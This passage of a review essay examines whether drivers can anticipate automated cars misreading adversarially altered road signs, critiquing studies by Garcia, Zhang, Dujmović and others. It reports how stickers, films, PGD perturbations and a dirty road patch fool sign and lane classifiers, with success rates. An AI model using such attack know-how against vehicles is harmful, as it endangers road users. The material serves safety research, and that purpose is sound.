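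They scored calibration by sorting the estimates into bands, such as 80–100%, and comparing the average estimate in each band with the share of those answers that were correct. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of estimates in each band. They measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a participant gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

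The 100 signs from the first version of the example show how the two scores work. In this table a tie counts as half:

| Driver's forecast | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 96% for every sign | 0 points | 0.5 |
| 100% for intact signs, 20% for altered ones | 0 points | 0.995 |
| 60% for intact signs, 40% for altered ones | 39 points | 0.995 |

The driver in the bottom row greatly underestimates how often the car reads signs correctly, but can tell which signs it is more likely to misread. The driver in the top row estimates the car's success rate exactly but does no better than chance at predicting which signs it will misread.

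Participants in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues were close to chance at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was about 0.59 to 0.60, depending on the model and question type, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, they also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. In a further experiment, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

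These figures don't transfer directly to drivers. Most participants lacked the knowledge to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, whereas a driver can usually read the sign and knows the right answer. But a driver gets no explanation from the car and has to judge before it responds. The study is useful here mainly as a design that researchers could copy with road signs.

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, add a useful detail to that design by paying people for accurate forecasts. Their 203 participants answered trivia questions in sets of 12. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either an AI system or another person, and received a bonus based on the accuracy of the second estimate. Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 points out of 12, and another person to beat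 them by 0.8. Those who saw the actual scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets.

Participants also expected the AI's performance to vary less between types of problem than a person's would. A similar assumption about cars would make failures harder to foresee, because a driver who thinks sign recognition is equally reliable on every sign has no reason to expect it to fail on one sign rather than another.

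### Can people foresee machine-vision errors at all?

There would be little point in testing or teaching drivers if the errors of image classifiers made no sense to people. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) argued that people have better intuitions about these errors than researchers had assumed. They told participants about a machine that looks at pictures and names what it sees, and that sometimes "gives surprising answers". They then showed participants pictures that had produced such answers and, in seven of the eight experiments, asked them to guess the machine's answer.

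Many of the pictures were abstract patterns that a classifier had labelled as familiar objects, such as a round golden blob labelled "bagel". Others were altered versions of ordinary images, including 100 handwritten digits that a classifier misread after some of their pixels were changed. For each digit, participants chose which of the nine other digits the classifier had mistaken it for. Zhou and Firestone compared altering the digits to an attacker making a car read a 45 mph sign as 75.

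In every experiment, most participants did better than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, accepted this but objected to the way Zhou and Firestone had presented it. They went back to the same data and calculated how often participants matched the machine on average. The two measures give very different impressions:

| Pictures | Labels on offer | Participants above chance | Average match with the machine | Match by pure guessing |
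|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | The machine's and a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | The machine's first and second choices | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
| Altered 3D objects | The machine's and a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The gap is widest with 48 labels because the threshold for counting as above chance was so low. Someone guessing at random on 48 pictures would match the machine once on average, so two matches were enough. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people who had exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of people guessing at random would have been counted as above chance. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on even half of the pictures.

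Dujmović and colleagues suspected that participants were ruling out implausible options by colour or shape. One picture, which a classifier had labelled "volcano", contained a fluorescent orange curve, so "volcano" was easy to pick if none of the alternatives suggested orange. The team repeated the task with ten of the patterns and four labels for each. With random alternatives, participants chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives also fitted the picture ("lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the orange curve), the figure fell to 28.5%, just above the 25% expected from guessing. For some other kinds of picture, including static-like images that the team generated, people did no better than chance.

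Dujmović and colleagues' argument is the stronger one for drivers. Zhou and Firestone were mainly interested in whether people and classifiers have something in common, and doing better than chance is enough to show that, but a driver needs to be right most of the time. In the test most like reading a speed limit sign, which used altered digits, people named the machine's wrong answer 16% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing.

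Zhou and Firestone suggested a reason to expect better results with physical attacks. They conjectured that if an alteration is visible, robust and able to fool several systems, the altered object will tend to look to people like whatever the machine mistakes it for. If so, a stop sign that software reads as "speed limit 45" should look slightly like a 45 sign. Dujmović and colleagues tested people on 20 patterns that at least nine out of ten classifiers labelled the same way. When the alternative labels were well chosen, people picked the machine's label less often than chance. This counts against the conjecture, but the patterns had no correct label, so it doesn't settle the matter for altered signs.

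Both papers tested a skill that drivers mostly don't need. Participants knew that the machine had given a surprising answer and had to work out which one. A driver needs to know whether the car will get the sign wrong, and it matters much less whether it labels a stop sign "yield" or "speed limit 45". Someone who is very bad at guessing which wrong label the car will give could still foresee all four failures among the 100 signs by suspecting any sign with something odd on it.

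That approach requires the alteration to be visible. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that people could decipher images with tiny changes at every point, the kind that a PGD attack produces. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reported that such changes do have some influence on people. But they can influence perception without giving a driver a warning to notice and act on.

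Ordinary errors are not easy to foresee either. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) compared people with thirteen image classifiers. The classifiers tended to make the same mistakes as one another, but people's accuracy was only mildly correlated with the classifiers' confidence. If the same is true of road signs, a driver who becomes wary when they find a sign hard to read will catch some of the car's errors and miss many others.

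## What drivers expect of altered signs

The most direct evidence on what drivers expect of altered signs comes from two studies by one research group, published in 2022 and 2025. In both, people looked at pictures of road signs and rated their agreement that they, or "the current AI technology", would recognise each one. Most expected the software to recognise an altered sign. The researchers concluded that people overestimate the software, but this is harder to establish because it depends on which software people had in mind and whether it would really have failed.

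### One stop sign, with and without a film

For the 2022 survey, Garcia and colleagues recruited 281 students at Old Dominion University in Virginia, who took part for course credit. They excluded 76 who failed at least one of two attention checks, which were statements telling people to choose "strongly disagree". The remaining 205 had an average age of just under 22, and about three quarters were women. The survey asked about driving experience, but the paper doesn't report the answers or mention a licence requirement, so some participants may not have been drivers.

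The stop sign questions came near the end of the questionnaire, after long sections on knowledge of AI and trust in it. Students saw a picture of an ordinary stop sign and one of the same sign under a multicoloured film. For each picture, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the statements "I think this image shows a stop sign" and "the current AI technology will classify this as an image of a stop sign". Nobody told them that the film was meant to fool software.

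| Who is looking | Intact sign | Altered sign | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student | 4.96 | 4.92 | 0.04 |
| The AI | 4.50 | 4.15 | 0.35 |

The students had almost no doubt about what they saw. They were slightly less sure of the AI, even with the intact sign, and the film lowered their rating of the AI much more than their rating of themselves. This difference in the film's effect is called an interaction, and one this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance, F(1, 204) = 27.17, p < .001. F compares the size of the effect with the variation between people, and p is the probability of an F at least that large if there were no real effect. The 204 is one less than the number of people in the analysis, which matters for the later study.

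The comparison with the students' own eyesight is somewhat unreliable because their self-ratings were so close to the maximum. Someone slightly less sure of the altered sign could still have chosen 5 for both. The drop of 0.35 in their ratings of the AI doesn't have this problem and is statistically clear on its own. So the students, on average, had some idea that the film would cause more trouble for software than for them.

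Many of the students showed no sign of that idea, though. At least 88 of the 205 (43%) rated the AI no lower on the altered sign than on the intact one. The paper doesn't report the exact number, but this minimum follows from its statistical tables. They imply that ratings of the AI fell by 72 points in total between the two signs, and that the squares of the individual changes add up to 162. Both totals fit if 117 students lowered their rating by one point and 45 raised it by one. If 118 had lowered it, increases would have had to total at least 46 points to keep the net fall at 72, and the squares would then have added up to at least 164, which is above 162.

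At least 118 of the 205 students (58%) agreed, somewhat or strongly, that the AI would see a stop sign. This follows from their average of 4.15, which is 0.85 below the maximum, a total shortfall of about 174 points. Each student who chose "neither agree nor disagree" or lower accounts for at least two of those points, so at most 87 students chose those answers.

### Trust went with optimism, understanding did not bring caution

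Students who trusted AI more also tended to expect more of it. Trust in AI for driving correlated with the rating for the altered sign (0.27), and general trust in AI with the rating for the intact one (0.30). These modest correlations leave most of the differences between students' ratings unexplained.

Students who felt that they understood AI rated it slightly higher on the intact sign (a correlation of 0.17). Ratings for the altered sign were not significantly related to self-rated understanding of AI in general, self-rated understanding of AI in driving, or scores on the knowledge questions. The paper gives no coefficients for these pairs. In a group of 205, a correlation of about 0.14 would normally be significant, but Garcia and colleagues corrected for testing many pairs at once, which raises the threshold. A strong link is therefore unlikely, but a weak one could have gone undetected.

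People who felt they understood AI did not rate it lower on the altered sign than others did, and they trusted AI more in general (0.39). Garcia and colleagues took this to mean that understanding general concepts may not be enough to understand a specific function of AI, especially under attack. That seems right, but neither the self-ratings nor the knowledge questions covered altered images, so the survey can't show how someone who had read about such attacks would have answered.

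### Which AI did they overestimate?

Garcia and colleagues compared the average of 4.15 with an accuracy of 0%, and so concluded that students "highly overestimated" the AI. They took the 0% from Eykholt and colleagues, whose method they used to make the film.

The paper doesn't report running the finished picture through a classifier. The name of the method doesn't show whether the picture would fool one, because an alteration's effect depends on its strength and on the classifier it was designed to fool, which the paper doesn't name. The film may well have fooled a classifier like those of Eykholt and colleagues, but readers have to take this on trust.

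Even in the original experiments, accuracy was 0% only in some conditions. LISA-CNN misclassified every photograph of the stop sign with the poster over it, but correctly classified four of 15 with the graffiti stickers. GTSRB-CNN correctly classified two of 15 with the abstract stickers.

LISA-CNN also turns out to be unusually easy to fool. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, took three network designs that are common in this research and trained each on American signs and on German signs. They designed alterations for each of the six resulting classifiers, printed the altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. One kind of alteration was inconspicuous, meant to pass for graffiti or dirt, and the other was blatant. The table shows how often each classifier gave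 the wrong answer that the researchers had chosen:

| Network design | Training signs | Inconspicuous alteration | Blatant alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | American | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB-CNN | American | 52.0% | 61.0% |
| CNN-STN | American | 0% | 0% |
| LISA-CNN | German | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| GTSRB-CNN | German | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| CNN-STN | German | 0% | 100% |

All six classifiers had read at least 98% of ordinary test pictures correctly, so their accuracy on clean signs didn't predict these differences. A 0% in the table doesn't prove that the classifier read the sign correctly, since it could have given another wrong answer. But the range is too wide for a single accuracy figure to describe "the current AI technology" on an altered stop sign, even within research laboratories. In tests on image files, Pavlitska and colleagues also found that general-purpose image classifiers were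 much less vulnerable than the standard research ones.

The benchmark fits cars on sale even less well, given that 28 of the 30 combinations that Wang and colleagues tested on commercial systems had no effect. A student who chose "somewhat agree" may have been about right if they were thinking of a new car, but would have been badly wrong if they were thinking of LISA-CNN, which presumably very few students had heard of.

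Garcia and colleagues reasonably chose an extreme case for a first exploration, because they wanted the pair of images most likely to produce a visible difference in people's answers. They listed the single pair of signs, the single type of attack and the self-reported answers among the study's limitations. The claim of overestimation depends on the benchmark, but the difference between the two ratings of the AI doesn't.

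### Did they think the machine was perfect?

Garcia and colleagues suggested that the high ratings could come from a "perfect automation schema", a belief that automation performs extremely well. People who hold this belief expect a machine to make few errors and may therefore trust it too much.

The survey did not measure the schema separately, and some of its results fit the idea poorly. Someone who believes automation is close to perfect should rate it at least as highly as themselves at reading an intact stop sign, but the students rated it almost half a point lower than themselves. Their average trust in AI for driving was 4.03 on a scale of 1 to 7, almost exactly the midpoint.

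A simpler explanation is that students recognized the altered sign as a stop sign and assumed that the software would too. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) reports that participants who were given no explanation of how an AI sorted images into two categories predicted that its answers would match their own. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* assumes the same tendency in its theory of how people interpret AI explanations.

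If drivers project in this way and also assume that machines are slightly worse at recognizing signs, that would produce the pattern in the 2022 survey. Garcia and colleagues gave a similar explanation, writing that participants had probably rated the AI as they would rate other people, a little below themselves.

The second study included pictures that people can't read, for which the two explanations lead to different predictions. Someone who thinks automation is nearly perfect might expect the software to recognize the sign anyway, while someone who projects their own perception onto the software would expect it to fail.

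### Eleven signs in four versions

Garcia and colleagues designed the 2025 study to fix the main weakness of the first, its reliance on one sign and one attack. They recruited 230 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants had to be in the United States and hold a driving licence, and received $6 for a session that took 55 minutes on average.

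The researchers excluded 64 people, more than a quarter of the participants: 14 had no driving licence, 34 appeared to have used software to fill in the survey, and 16 missed at least one attention check. The remaining 166 were 37 years old on average, with about 16 years of driving experience, and 70% were men. They were a better sample of drivers than the students, though people who do paid online tasks may not be typical of drivers either.

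The eleven types of sign included stop, yield and speed limit signs, as well as signs for school zones, roundabouts and traffic signals ahead. There were two pictures of each type, and each picture came in four versions:

- intact
- with a PGD attack, which most people can't see
- with a physical attack, which they can
- scrambled, with the individual pixels mixed up so that neither people nor software should be able to read the sign

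Participants rated all 88 pictures twice on a scale from 1 to 7, once for themselves and once for "the current AI technology". Some rated for the AI first and others for themselves first, and the pictures appeared in random order. The statement always named the sign that was in the picture, but participants didn't know this. As in 2022, the researchers didn't mention that they had altered any of the signs.

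| Version of the sign | Average rating, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Intact | 6.16 |
| PGD attack | 6.16 |
| Physical attack | 6.15 |
| Scrambled | 2.54 |

Across all versions, participants rated themselves at 5.33 and the AI at 5.18. Garcia and colleagues found no significant interaction between the viewer (human or AI) and the version viewed (p = .341). They had expected people to overestimate the AI more on PGD images than on physically altered ones, but this didn't happen either. They concluded that people overestimate the AI on both kinds of attack, because ratings were around 6 out of 7 when accuracy should have been 0%.

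The averages in the table appear to combine participants' ratings of themselves and of the AI, since their mean is 5.25, halfway between the overall self-rating of 5.33 and the AI's 5.18. The paper gives no separate figures for the AI, so the most important number, its rating on physically altered signs, is missing. That rating can't be far from 6. If participants rated the AI 0.15 below themselves on every version, they gave it about 6.08 on physically altered signs. Even if the whole difference came from those signs, they gave it 5.85.

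### A sign that looks intact

Participants rated PGD images exactly as highly as intact ones. These ratings don't show whether participants knew about adversarial attacks, because people can't see the pattern that PGD adds. Even an engineer who had worked on PGD attacks for ten years would see an ordinary stop sign and rate it as one.

The engineer's answer is hard to call a mistake. Hardly any normal-looking signs on the road carry an invisible attack, so the best forecast for a normal-looking sign is the success rate for normal signs. To find out whether people understand PGD attacks, researchers would have to tell them that someone had altered a particular picture this way and then ask what the software would do.

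The physical attacks are a fairer test because people can see them. Garcia and colleagues describe the altered images as visibly distinct from the intact ones. Someone who knew that such patterns can make sign recognition fail would have had a reason to give these images lower ratings, but on average people didn't.

The benchmark in the 2025 study is no more reliable than the one in 2022. Garcia and colleagues again took the 0% accuracy figure for physical attacks from Eykholt and colleagues, and they don't report testing any of the 88 pictures on a classifier. Eykholt and colleagues altered only stop and right-turn signs, so their experiments provide no accuracy figure for ten of the eleven sign types in the 2025 study, including speed limit and yield.

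The scrambled images help answer the question about perfect automation. People gave them low ratings, apparently for the AI as well as for themselves. This is easier to explain if people judge the software by what they themselves can see. Garcia and colleagues took the low ratings as evidence that people know the AI is vulnerable to some manipulated images, but people can doubt that AI could read a scrambled image without knowing anything about AI.

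### One person counted eleven times

The 2025 study evidently analysed each person's answers on the eleven types of sign as if they had come from eleven different people. It reports the comparison between self and AI as F(1, 1824) = 6.64, p = .010. In the 2022 survey, the second number in brackets, the error degrees of freedom, was one less than the number of people. In the 2025 study, with 166 people and one extra variable, it should have been about 164. The reported 1,824 is two less than 166 multiplied by eleven.

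This makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. Someone who thinks they read stop signs slightly better than software does will probably think the same about yield signs, so the second answer adds little information. A rough correction divides F by 1 + 10*r*, where *r* is the correlation between one person's self–AI gaps on different signs. With 166 people, F must be about 3.9 to be significant, and the corrected F falls below that once *r* passes 0.07, which the true correlation could easily do. The gap of 0.15 between self and AI may therefore be chance, although the much larger gap in the 2022 survey suggests that people rate software a little below themselves.

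The missing interaction may also be due to a fault in the analysis, which adjusted for how safety-critical each participant rated each sign, from 1 to 7. Unless researchers first centre such a rating on its average, common statistical software tests the other effects for a sign rated 0, which doesn't exist on this scale. That may have happened here. The scrambled signs scored 3.6 points below the others. Given the spread of answers in the paper, a gap that large should produce an F in the hundreds even with 166 people, but the paper reports 20.16. If so, the test for an interaction had the same fault and may have missed differences in how participants treated the AI on some versions.

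*Human Perception of AI Capabilities in Identifying Malicious Roadway Signs* (Garcia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), an earlier one-page conference abstract, points in that direction. It appears to describe the same experiment, with the same four versions of each sign. Participants rated the AI significantly below themselves on intact and physically altered signs, but not on PGD ones. The differences were small, and a gap can be significant in one condition and not in another by chance, so the two reports don't necessarily conflict. The abstract presents the PGD result as evidence that people don't understand the AI's vulnerability to PGD attacks, but this interpretation has the same problem, that nobody can see the alteration.

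The abstract dates from November 2021. If it does describe the same data, the 2025 paper records what people thought about a year before ChatGPT came out, and some of them may answer differently now. (Part of the data from the 2022 survey also went to a conference in 2021, the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.)

### Important signs and generous raters

At the end of the 2025 study, participants rated how far they agreed that each sign was "safety-critical". They gave most signs a high score (above 5). Signs with a high score got higher recognition ratings than signs with a medium one, both for the participants themselves and for the AI, on the intact, PGD and physically altered versions but not on the scrambled versions.

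Garcia and colleagues suggested that people may expect software to concentrate on important signs, as a careful human driver might. They considered this a misunderstanding, because computer vision processes all signs alike. They also suggested that people see stop signs more often than roundabout signs and find them easier to recognise. Since the pattern was the same whether people were judging themselves or the AI, familiarity seems at least as likely an explanation.

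A third possibility is that some people tend to choose higher numbers. A participant who likes to answer 7 would rate signs as both more critical and more recognisable without seeing any connection between the two, and the analysis did not separate differences between people from differences between signs. The scrambled signs would follow this pattern less closely, since even these participants can see that they are unreadable.

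A driver who expects software to be better at recognizing stop signs than some rarely seen sign could well be right, though for the wrong reason. A classifier processes every image by the same steps, but it usually does better on types of sign for which it had many training pictures. The American collection that Eykholt and colleagues used had far more pictures of some types than of others, and they kept only the 17 most common of its 47 types.

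The habit of choosing high numbers may also have inflated the correlations with trust. In the 2025 study, people who trusted AI in general rated its sign recognition higher (a correlation of 0.43), but they also rated their own higher (0.33), and trusting AI is no obvious reason to be better at reading road signs. Trust in AI for driving is better evidence because it correlated with the AI ratings (0.28) but not significantly with the self-ratings (0.08). The 0.28 is almost the same as the 0.27 for the altered sign in 2022, so the modest link between trust and optimism about the AI is one of the few results that appeared in both studies.

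### Why did the drop disappear?

In 2022, students rated the AI 0.35 lower for a visibly altered stop sign, and themselves 0.04 lower. In 2025, the corresponding drop was 0.01, and flaws in the interaction test can't account for that. The 2022 scale had four steps between its lowest and highest answers and the 2025 scale had six, so the 2022 drops correspond to about 0.53 and 0.06 on the 2025 scale. If participants in 2025 had reacted the same way, the combined average of AI ratings and self-ratings would have been almost 0.3 lower for physically altered signs than for intact ones.

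How participants saw the altered sign probably explains much of this. The students answered four questions about two pictures of the same stop sign, which differed only in the film. Anyone comparing them would wonder what the film was for, and might guess that the researchers expected a different answer. In the 2025 study, the altered signs were scattered among 88 pictures of eleven types, so a participant might see a patterned stop sign long after the clean one.

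The scrambled signs may have added to the effect, because people tend to rate each image relative to the others they see. Next to a picture with no recognisable sign, a stop sign with a coloured pattern looks easy to read, and the difference between it and a clean one seems too small to change the rating by a point.

Fatigue is another possible explanation, since each participant gave 176 ratings on nearly identical questions. Garcia and colleagues list it among the limitations, but they argue that participants must have been paying attention, because they rated intact signs high and scrambled ones low. But telling those two apart takes only a glance, so someone on their 140th picture could still do it while no longer noticing, or caring about, a pattern on an otherwise legible sign.

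The alterations may also have been less striking than the film on the 2022 stop sign, or the effect may occur only with stop signs and disappear in an average over eleven types. The paper doesn't give results for each type, which would have helped to check this. The participants also differed, as one group were students in their early twenties and the other were mostly older, paid and male.

The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but an experiment could. Researchers could show each person a single sign, either clean or altered, and ask what the software will do with it. If the people who saw the altered sign still gave lower ratings, the 2022 drop would not depend on seeing the two versions together.

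The 2025 arrangement is closer to real driving in one respect, because drivers don't see a clean stop sign next to the one with stickers. If people become cautious only when they can compare the two, the caution they showed in 2022 wouldn't help much at a junction.

### Most people expected success

Even without the 0% benchmark, the two studies show that neither group, on average, expected the software to fail on a sign that people could read. In 2022, at least 58% of students agreed that the AI would recognise the altered stop sign. In 2025, even if the AI's average rating on physically altered signs was as low as 5.85, at least 62% of those ratings must have been above the midpoint, on the side of agreement.

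This expectation matters for takeovers whether or not the participants were overestimating sign recognition. If a car misses a sign with stickers on it, most drivers who think like these participants won't expect the failure. The ratings don't show how strongly they held the expectation, or whether they would have dropped it as soon as the car failed to slow down. The participants were also answering questions at a computer, with nothing at stake and no reason to think about braking.

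Garcia and colleagues acknowledge two further gaps in the 2025 study. They didn't measure how familiar participants were with AI in cars, so they couldn't tell whether experienced users would have been more cautious. They also never asked whether participants had detected the attacks, and although every picture had a comment box, very few people wrote anything substantial. A high rating for a visibly altered sign could therefore have come from someone who saw the pattern and dismissed it, or from someone who never noticed it.

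## Whether drivers notice an attack and foresee what the car will do

Ratings of still pictures don't show whether people missed an alteration or saw it and dismissed it. Psychologists make that distinction using the idea of situation awareness, which Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, formally defined in 1995. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* lists its three parts as perceiving what is around you, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

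A driver who notices stickers on a stop sign and understands that they may stop the software from recognising it can foresee that the car will carry on into the junction. A driver can also foresee this without understanding the stickers' effect, by seeing that the car isn't slowing down.

In *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023) looked for all three parts of situation awareness. They recruited 100 US car owners through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. All had driving licences, and about half had used driving assistance functions at least sometimes.

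### A stop sign and a dirty road

Participants saw pictures of a stop sign and a local road, each in an intact and an altered version. The altered sign had a pattern made by the ShapeShifter method, and the altered road had a dirty-looking patch designed to make lane-keeping software misjudge the lane. Nobody told participants about the tampering.

For each picture, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that it showed a stop sign (or showed the lane lines clearly), and that the AI would recognise the sign or the lines. They also rated whether a human driver would drive there safely, and whether the AI would. The questions about safe driving required participants to predict what would happen (projection), which the surveys by Garcia and colleagues did not.

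The F values below all have 1 and 99 degrees of freedom, and all are statistically significant:

| Effect | Recognition | Safe driving |
|---|---|---|
| Lower ratings for altered pictures | 336.34 | 275.1 |
| Lower ratings for AI than for humans | 36.18 | 110.92 |
| Alteration lowers ratings more for AI than for humans | None reported | 31.55 |
| Effect of alteration differs between sign and road | 26.33 | 51.99 |
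| Human–AI gap differs between sign and road | 7.29 | None reported |
| Human–AI gap depends on both alteration and scene | 15.22 | 8.95 |

For the bottom row, participants rated the AI's recognition of both the sign and the road below their own with intact pictures. With altered pictures, they rated it below their own only for the sign. They also had more doubts that the AI would drive safely at the altered sign than on the patched road. Zhang and colleagues suggest in their presentation slides that the public may have heard of the stop sign research.

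The wording may be a simpler explanation for the difference in recognition. Participants rated whether they could see the lane lines "clearly", but only whether the AI would detect them. Someone who could see the lines faintly under the dirt had a reason to give a lower rating for themselves but not for the AI. The statements about stop signs and safe driving had no such mismatch, so the difference for safe driving needs another explanation.

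Participants rated the AI lower on the altered pictures than on the unaltered ones, so they evidently saw that something was wrong. Their average ratings for the altered pictures still stayed above 4, the midpoint of the scale. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that participants were unaware of the attacks, but it shows only that they still leaned towards expecting success. As in the 2022 survey, comparing the two versions may have made participants more cautious.

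### A missed sign and a safe stop

Whether participants were too optimistic depends on what the car would have done. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested the ShapeShifter sign and two other altered stop signs on a simulated car. The car approached each sign at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, in three kinds of light and three kinds of weather.

The ShapeShifter pattern hid the sign from the detector in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, but it made the car cross the stop line only at 10 mph. The other two altered signs never made it cross. The car had usually detected the sign from further away and kept it in memory. At 10 mph, the car spent so many frames near the sign without detecting it that it dropped the sign from memory.

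A participant who doubted that the AI would recognise the sign, but trusted the car to stop, could therefore have been right at four of the five speeds. The result also complicates Wang and colleagues' reasoning that higher speeds make an altered sign harder to detect, because driving slowly can be worse if the car deletes its record of a sign after going long enough without detecting it.

This was one simulated system, but later work by Li, Dai and Xiong supports the same conclusion. They tested three physical attacks on two detectors in driving simulation software, and none succeeded often once they accounted for the car's motion and the rest of its system. Some detection failures did occur at the distance where human drivers expect braking to begin, which is when a driver watching the car would start to wonder whether it will brake.

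### What people saw in the videos

After rating the pictures, each participant in the study by Zhang and colleagues watched one of two simulated drives, chosen at random and about 11 seconds long. The researchers told participants to imagine being in the car and to supervise it. Supervising the car is a Level 2 duty, although the researchers had designed the study around Level 3.

Forty-three people saw a video in which the car drives normally for five seconds, reaches the dirty patch, swerves left and hits an oncoming truck. The other 57 saw a video by Shen and colleagues in which the car fails to recognise the altered stop sign and overshoots it near a junction, without an accident. Everyone then described what they thought had happened, and two researchers sorted the answers by theme. One answer could belong to several themes.

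Of the 57 answers about the stop sign, the researchers coded 54 as saying that the car or the AI stopped, and 13 as saying that the AI did not stop or that a human intervened. These add up to 67, so at least ten answers fell under both themes. The 54 therefore include people who noticed a failure, such as one participant who wrote that the AI had ignored the sign and the human had to stop the car. Between 41 and 44 people, more than 70% of the 57, said that the car stopped without mentioning a failure to stop or human intervention.

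Viewers who said the car stopped may have been right. Shen and colleagues included stops beyond the line when they measured how often their simulated car stopped. A car that halts two metres into the junction has stopped but also committed a violation. Most viewers either missed the violation or didn't think it worth mentioning.

Only three of the 57 participants mentioned that something was wrong with the sign itself. One described it as "somewhat odd looking (possibly vandalized)", according to the slides by Zhang and colleagues. All 57 had rated a picture of the altered sign a few minutes earlier, and as a group they had given altered pictures lower ratings, but almost nobody used the alteration to explain what the car did in the video. Ratings of still images can't reveal comprehension, meaning whether people who perceive that a sign looks odd also connect it with the car's mistake.

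Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the sign's size and the viewing angle and distance may have made the pattern hard to spot in the video. Some people may also have seen the pattern but not mentioned it, because the question asked what happened, not what the sign looked like.

Viewers of the road video understood more. Twenty-eight of the 43 (65.1%) blamed an error, malfunction or confusion in the AI, and 19 (44.2%) said specifically that it had misread the lane lines. Twenty-four (55.8%) mentioned the condition of the road, and 22 (51.2%) the collision.

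### Before and after the crash

Participants said they would take over in both situations, and those who had watched the crash said so more strongly, t(98) = 6.66, p < .001. (Like F, t compares a difference with the variation between people.) This group was also much less satisfied with the car and more confident that they would drive more safely than the AI. However, they gave these answers after seeing how the drive ended.

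In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), who designed the road patch, asked 100 people with driving experience to imagine that the car was steering itself. Participants saw the view through the windscreen at five moments, from 3 seconds to 1 second before the car would leave its lane, and said each time whether they would take over. The last moment was just before the patch started to affect the steering.

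Even then, fewer than 25% would have taken over with the most conspicuous of the three versions of the patch. At 2.5 seconds or more before the car left its lane, fewer than 20% would have. For the two subtler versions, the figure at that stage was below 15%, about the same as for a clean patch with no pattern. The study included only people who were content to let the car steer on the unaltered road, which left out the most nervous drivers. These answers were also hypothetical, but they come closer to measuring foresight than answers from people who had just watched a collision.

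### Black ice and rolling stops

Zhang and colleagues explain their results by mental models, the pictures of the world that people build from experience. Several viewers of the road video thought the patch was ice or water, and one suggested that "a patch of black ice" had made the car swerve. The researchers also note that human drivers often overshoot stop signs, so viewers may not have recognised this as a violation.

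A driver who blames the crash on ice has no reason to watch the software more closely at the next dirty patch on a warm day, because ice would make any car slide, whoever was steering. A driver who thinks spilled paint made the software fail is also wrong about the cause, but knows to watch the software at similar patches.

Neither group, on average, believed that an intentional attack had caused what they saw, but for the same reason, this matters little. Road viewers agreed more than stop sign viewers that the situation "was caused by accident", but that phrase could mean that nobody intended it, or it could have made people think of the crash they had just watched.

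The written answers support the ice explanation, although the paper doesn't report how many people gave it. The rolling-stop explanation is more speculative, because none of the quoted answers mentions how human drivers behave at stop signs. The failure may simply have been hard to see in the video, since the sign was small, the car did stop and there was no collision. Because only one video showed a collision, it is also impossible to tell whether people understand lane errors better than sign errors or just pay more attention to crashes. A stop sign video that ended in a collision would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

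### Trust followed the crash

Zhang and colleagues asked the same questions about knowledge and trust at the start and end of the survey. People who saw the stop sign video trusted AI in driving more than those who saw the road video, and the gap was wider at the end, F(1, 98) = 20.72, p < .001. Wariness of AI rose mainly among people who watched the crash.

In both videos, a car failed because its software misread an altered scene. Judging by these answers, people reacted more to the damage than to the error. People who watched the stop sign video tended to rate their basic understanding of AI higher afterwards, although most had described the video without mentioning a failure. A driver whose car overshoots a few quiet junctions without harm could be similarly reassured.

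Participants in both groups also felt more aware of how automated cars use AI to perceive their surroundings, though they had only answered questions and looked at pictures and a video. But they agreed slightly less that knowing more about this would increase their trust in AI (p = .035).

### What drivers wanted the car to tell them

Zhang and colleagues also asked what information the AI system should provide. Again, one answer could count under several themes:

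| Information wanted | Road video (43 people) | Stop sign video (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| An alert | 79.1% | 33.3% |
| Explicit mention of the stop sign | Not applicable | 35.1% |
| An explanation of the AI's decisions | 46.5% | 19.3% |
| An explanation of its errors | 41.9% | 14.0% |
| A request to take over | 25.6% | Not reported |

In the stop sign group, 25 people (43.9%) gave answers suggesting that they did not see why a human needed to take over. In their discussion, the researchers describe this as "more than half", which doesn't match their own count.

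However, the two groups answered different questions. Road viewers were asked what would help drivers "safely take over the control", while stop sign viewers were asked what would help them "avoid the STOP sign violation". Although the wording of the second question made clear that there had been a violation, 25 stop sign viewers still seemed confused. The wording itself may have confused them, because as far as they could tell, the car they had just watched had stopped at the sign. The question also didn't refer to taking over, which may be one reason fewer of them asked for an alert.

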